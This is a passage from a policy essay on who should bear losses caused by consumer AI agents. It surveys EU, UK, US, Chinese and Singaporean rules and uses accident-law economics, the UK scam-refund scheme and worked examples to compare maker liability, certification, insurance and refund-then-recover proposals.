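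In January 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published a report on agentic AI, which it presented as early thinking, not formal guidance. The regulator stressed that organizations remain responsible for how their agents use personal data. UK data protection law applies to app makers and model providers that handle personal data. Like the AI Act, the law exempts purely personal activities, so it generally doesn't cover someone whose agent reads a friend's messages at home.

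**China** has taken the most direct action against a particular agent. In March 2026, according to press reports, government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office computers. Some had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. The notices were instructions to state bodies and their staff, not a published law. Private individuals could still use OpenClaw at home, and some local governments offered support to businesses that built on it.

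The notices are effective for an employer that controls its own machines, but they don't address how to make an agent safe, which is the question consumers need answered.

### The user at home

Under the AI Act, a company that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to supervise it. These duties don't apply to consumers who use such a system at home. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the companies' duties light, because companies don't clearly have to implement the oversight measures that the provider designed.

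Reed and colleagues suggest that the regulated business using an AI system should remain primarily responsible, while regulators also consider what developers and others in the supply chain knew and could have prevented. This is a reasonable compromise for a bank. A family has no regulated business in the chain, so the suggestion works only if regulators make another party primarily responsible. The Cyber Resilience Act does this to some extent by making the app maker responsible for safe settings.

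The AI Act lets ordinary people complain to a national authority about a suspected violation, but it doesn't give them a right to sue. Even with regulation, they have to check things themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticizes the Digital Fairness Act for still leaving too much of the work to users.

### Duties and dates

| Party | Main duty | Legal source | Date of effect |
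|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Document the model and publish a summary of its training data | EU AI Act | August 2025; AI Office enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents | EU AI Act | August 2025; AI Office enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Large model developer | Publish safety practices and report critical incidents | California and New York laws | January 2026 in California; January 2027 in New York |
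| App maker | Avoid harmful manipulation | EU AI Act | February 2025 |
| App maker | Make clear to people that they are dealing with AI | EU AI Act | August 2, 2026 |
| App maker, if the agent is high-risk | Provide human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity | EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026 | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| App maker, platform vendor or commercial add-on author | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | EU Cyber Resilience Act | September 11, 2026 |
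| App maker, platform vendor or commercial add-on author | Provide secure defaults and security updates | EU Cyber Resilience Act | December 11, 2027 |
| App maker in the US | Avoid unfair or deceptive security practices | Federal Trade Commission Act | In force |
| Host service | Avoid deceptive online interfaces | Proposed EU Digital Fairness Act | None yet; 12 months after entry into force |
| Business that uses agents with UK customers | Answer for what the agent tells or does to them | UK consumer law | In force; guidance from March 2026 |
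| Organization that uses agents in Singapore | Limit, test and monitor them | Voluntary framework | January 2026 |
| Chinese state body | Keep OpenClaw off office computers | Internal notices | March 2026 |
| Private user | No deployer duties | EU AI Act exemption | In force |

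## Which division of responsibility would prevent the most harm?

Courts and regulators mostly apply laws written before agents existed. Economists who study accident law ask which rule leads to the lowest total cost of accidents and precautions. For consumer agents, their analysis suggests that app makers should bear most losses and careless users should bear part of their own.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that, apart from doing justice, accident law should minimize the combined cost of harm, precautions, insurance and the legal system. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain that when any one of several parties could prevent an accident alone, the loss should fall on whoever could do so at the lowest cost, whether that is the injurer, the victim or a third party. Economists call this party the least-cost avoider, or cheapest cost avoider. The parties could arrange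 this themselves if bargaining cost nothing, but the buyer of a headset can't negotiate with a model provider, a skill author and a bank before each purchase.

Often, though, preventing the most harm requires care from more than one party. A confirmation step and a spending cap each stop some bad payments that the other misses. If one party bears the whole loss, the others have no reason to help prevent it.

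### A $1,000 loss

To take an example with invented figures, suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing its user a $1,000 loss. The app maker can add a safeguard for $10 per user, and the user can take precautions that require $15 worth of time and effort.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 10% | $100 | $100 |
| User only | $15 | 7% | $70 | $85 |
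| App maker only | $10 | 4% | $40 | $50 |
| Both | $25 | 2% | $20 | $45 |

If users bear every loss, they spend $15 on precautions to avoid $30 in expected losses, while makers do nothing. Precautions and remaining losses total $85. If makers bear every loss, they spend $10 to avoid $60, and users take no precautions because they know they will get their money back. The total is then $50.

The best result comes when the maker has to compensate only careful users. A careless user would then face an expected loss of $40, so it makes sense to spend $15 on care. Since the maker has to compensate users who take care, it adds the safeguard too, and the total falls to $45.

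Splitting every loss evenly doesn't achieve this. The maker still adds its safeguard, but the user's care would then prevent only $20 in expected losses, and the user would keep only half of that saving. The user won't spend $15 to save $10, so the total is $50. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that fixed shares generally have this weakness, because each party pays the full cost of its own care but gets only part of the benefit.

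Most of the improvement in the example comes from the app maker. Once the app maker has added the safeguard, precautions by the user are worthwhile only if they cost less than $20. Setting a spending cap once probably costs less than that, but reading fifty approval requests a day doesn't, especially since people tend to stop reading them.

### When someone can't pay or can't see the risk

Liability has little effect on people who have no money. Suppose a flaw in a skill could cause a $1,000 loss, and the skill's author could cut the chance of that from 10% to 4% by spending $8. That would avoid $60 in expected losses. But if the author has only $50, a court can't take more than that, so the $8 fix saves the author only $3.

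In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) calls this the judgment-proof problem and lists four responses: making a party with some control over the injurer pay, requiring minimum assets, regulating safety and using criminal law. For skills, the party made to pay would be the registry or the app maker. A minimum-assets rule would exclude most hobbyists, and criminal penalties seem far too harsh for a careless sentence in a free skill.

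Users who can't see the risk cause a different problem. Someone who thinks the chance of the loss is 1% expects to lose $10, so they won't spend $15 on care. This person gets no compensation under the rule that protects only careful users. The maker then owes nothing and has no reason to add the safeguard, so the total goes back up to $100.

A milder rule avoids this. Suppose the maker covers all of a careful user's losses and 60% of a careless user's. Users who know the risk still take care, because carelessness would cost them $16 on average. If users don't know the risk, the maker pays most of their losses and still adds the safeguard.

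| Rule | Total if users know the risk | Total if users underestimate it and take no care |
|---|---|---|
| Users bear every loss | $85 | $100 |
| Each side bears half | $50 | $50 |
| App makers bear every loss | $50 | $50 |
| App makers pay only careful users | $45 | $100 |
| App makers pay careful users in full and careless users 60% | $45 | $50 |

The table assumes that buyers can't tell a safe agent from a risky one, and buyers of security products usually can't. *Economics and Internet Security* (Moore and Anderson, 2011) explains that buyers who can't judge security refuse to pay more for it, so vendors spend on marketing instead of engineering. If buyers could tell the difference, they would pay up to $50 extra for an agent with the safeguard, and makers would add it even without liability.

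The table also leaves out legal costs. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. A maker that bears every loss pays out $40 per user on average, so lawsuits could add another $40. That would bring the total to $90, which is worse than leaving the loss with informed users. If suing costs more than the user lost, nobody sues and the maker can ignore the rule. Liability for small losses therefore works only with a cheap way to get a refund, which payment systems have had for decades.

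### Cash machines in two countries

American and British banks ran similar cash machines under different rules. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson describes how an American court believed a customer over her bank's experts. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer had committed fraud. When British customers complained, their banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have robbed them.

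The American rule invited false claims, but these cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year. The rule also encouraged banks to use better security, such as video cameras. In Britain, bank staff who stole from customers knew they were unlikely to get caught, and without central records of complaints the banks couldn't see patterns of fraud. In June 1992 a British minister put the error rate at no more than 1 in 1.5 million transactions. During a lawsuit, the figure rose to 1 in 34,000. Anderson, who was advising the customers in that case, guessed 1 in 10,000.

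Moore adds in *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* that British banks had higher fraud losses per person. This compares only two countries, which differed in more than their refund rules.

Moore also compares two groups of losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2023, $628 million from crimes for which banks and other intermediaries usually pay and $11.5 billion from crimes for which they usually don't. Moore attributes the gap to incentives. That may be partly right, but the second group includes investment scams and fake business invoices, where a single loss can be very large. People whose banks have already refunded them also have less reason to contact the FBI.

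### The UK's refund rule

The UK has tested shared liability more directly. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most victims of domestic bank transfer scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The customer's bank usually pays within five business days, and the bank that received the money reimburses it for half. The customer's bank may deduct up to £100 and may refuse claims from customers who weren't cautious enough, but it can do neither if a vulnerability kept the customer from protecting themselves.

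Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, compares the first year of the rule with 2023. The value of these scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The five companies with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. This is the pattern to expect if liability was reducing fraud, although unusually high rates also tend to fall on their own.

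Frontier Economics had no comparison group because the rule applied to every bank at once. Its results also largely omit investment scams, because victims may take more than a year to report them.

Refunds don't seem to have made people careless. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the first 18 months, victims got back 88% of the money they lost to scams covered by the rule, and banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. This is weak evidence, however, because only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the rule existed, and the prospect of a refund couldn't have made the rest less careful.

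The rule cost banks and other payment companies an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. But some fraudsters may have moved to international transfers, which the rule doesn't cover. If the rule caused the whole £39 million rise in international transfer scams, and reduced late-reported scams as much as the others, Frontier Economics calculates that the outcome ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the rule was probably worthwhile, because fraud would likely have grown without it.

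In theory, an even split gives each party only a weak incentive to prevent harm. It seems to have worked in Britain because receiving banks, which held the fraudsters' accounts, had previously paid almost nothing. Makers of agent apps are in a similar position today. The British rule also left out the online platforms and phone companies where many scams begin, which some of the people Frontier Economics interviewed thought was a mistake. A rule for agents that covered only banks would have the same flaw.

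### Making the app maker pay

Shapira and colleagues report that scholars have proposed making companies pay for their agents' harm through product liability or unjust enrichment. Under unjust enrichment, a court makes a company give up profits it earned unfairly at other people's expense. *Operational Agency* (2026) would treat a developer as knowing about any risk recorded in its agent's logs, and would judge users by what they knew, or could have known, about what the agent could do.

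Liability may raise prices, but users already pay these costs through their losses, and the total is lower when the maker has a reason to prevent them. In the example, a maker that bears every loss spends $50 more per user and will try to pass that on. Someone who gives an agent only a prepaid card would then help pay for people who give it their main account. Makers could reduce this subsidy by charging less to customers who set a low spending limit.

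Responsibility is harder to assign for open-source agents. EU law already exempts non-commercial projects, which couldn't afford repeated $1,000 claims. The exemption makes free agents look cheaper than they are, because their users bear the losses. It is probably still better than making volunteers pay, as long as it doesn't cover companies that sell hosted versions of the same software.

The app maker would also want the model provider to pay a share when the model was at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a precedent in Colorado. In some discrimination cases involving automated decisions, a 2026 law there divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed.

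### Letting the platform decide

A company such as Apple or Google can block a dangerous agent for everyone at once, and it can afford to pay claims. But it can also use security as a pretext for blocking a rival's agent. The best available remedy is certified delegation, Zhang and Xu's proposal to guarantee access for agents that meet a set standard.

But certification wouldn't correct the platform's own incentives. A vendor that approves a bad agent usually loses very little. Moore and Anderson add that a new platform needs outside developers, who find strict security a burden, so platforms tend to neglect security until they dominate the market. That probably describes young skill registries better than it describes Apple.

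If platforms had to share the losses from agents they approve, they would have a reason to check them carefully. They would also be tempted to reject small and open-source agents, which have no large company to repay the platform. Requiring platforms to admit certified agents would limit this, but a platform should then owe less when a certified agent fails, because it could not have rejected it. App stores would presumably recover their share of the losses through higher fees.

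### A safe harbor for certified agents

A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets a set standard. In the example, the law could protect any maker that adds the $10 safeguard. Makers would add it, and users would bear the remaining losses. The total would be $45 if users know the risk and $50 if they don't, which matches the best rule in the table. There would be few lawsuits, and a small company would know in advance what it had to do.

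The weakness is that someone has to choose the right safeguard and keep the list current. A protected maker has no reason to add a cheap new defense that isn't on the list. Shavell similarly argues that negligence rules don't reward research that courts can't easily measure. Moore and Anderson report that companies have repeatedly gamed the Common Criteria, a security certification scheme.

Certification can also miss mistakes in deployment. Anderson's study of cash machines found that most fraud came from errors in how banks installed and ran encryption products, while governments were certifying those products against sophisticated technical attacks. An agent could likewise pass every test with its sandbox on and then reach customers with it off.

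Supporters of certification could answer that testers should examine the agent as customers receive it and repeat the tests whenever the model changes. Certification could also reduce the maker's share of a loss without removing it, so the maker would still gain from exceeding the standard. But repeated testing would cost a small company much more per user than it would cost Google, and an open-source project would need a sponsor to pay for it.

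### Compulsory insurance

A law could require companies that sell agents to carry liability insurance, as many countries require of drivers. This would protect users from makers that can't pay damages. According to Shavell's general theory, insurance can also preserve the maker's incentive to take care if the insurer can observe what the maker does. If users in the example are careful, a fair premium would be $20 per user for an agent with the safeguard and $70 for one without it, so the maker would still spend the $10 on the safeguard.

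If the insurer can't tell the two agents apart, it charges the same premium for both and the incentive weakens. Insurers usually respond by covering only part of the loss.

Agents are also difficult to insure because a single new attack could hit millions of users in the same week, whereas car accidents mostly happen one at a time. Insurers might refuse to cover them, or charge so much that only companies rich enough to pay their own claims could stay in the market. A law could reduce this risk by requiring cover only for modest losses at first, perhaps a few thousand dollars per user.

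Users could instead buy their own insurance, which Shavell notes compensates people far more cheaply than lawsuits do. But users' insurance alone would give app makers no reason to prevent the losses. It might suit users of OpenClaw, since a free program has no income to pay premiums.

### Refund first, recover later

Under the last proposal, one party refunds the user quickly and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. For payments, the bank is the natural party to refund the user, because it has the money and already handles disputes. This makes small losses worth pursuing, because a bank that has made 5,000 refunds of $900 each over one app has $4.5 million to recover.

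Banks would object that they are often not the least-cost avoider, since they can't see what the user asked the agent to do. If they couldn't recover the money, they would block more agents or raise fees for customers who have never used one. The British experience is mildly reassuring. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports that the regulator saw no evidence of companies leaving the market. But in Britain the receiving bank is easy to find and has to pay half the reimbursement, while the maker of an agent may be hard to find and have no obligation to pay.

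Recovery also requires proof, and Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that no current agent framework keeps the records needed to assign responsibility. They propose measuring each party's contribution by how much less likely the harm would have been without its decisions. Nobody tests skills in combination, because one company would pay for testing that benefits everyone.

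If neither party in the example took care, care by the maker would have cut the chance of the loss by six percentage points, and care by the user would have cut it by three. Under this rule, if both should have foreseen the danger, the maker would owe $667 of the $1,000 and the user would bear $333. In a real case, investigators would have to estimate these figures from logs and repeated runs. Britain's fixed shares are cruder but need no such investigation, so they are more practical for a $900 payment.

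The scheme would also need limits, because a user could regret a purchase and blame the agent. Britain's scheme excludes disputes about the quality of goods. A scheme for agents could begin with payments caused by prompt injection, where the planted text is evidence that something went wrong.

With OpenClaw, the bank might find nobody to recover the refund from, so its other customers would pay for it. The bank could reasonably set a low limit on payments by agents that have no insured company behind them. If the bank could recognize such payments, a $100 limit would have allowed the $40 headset purchase and blocked the $900 deposit.
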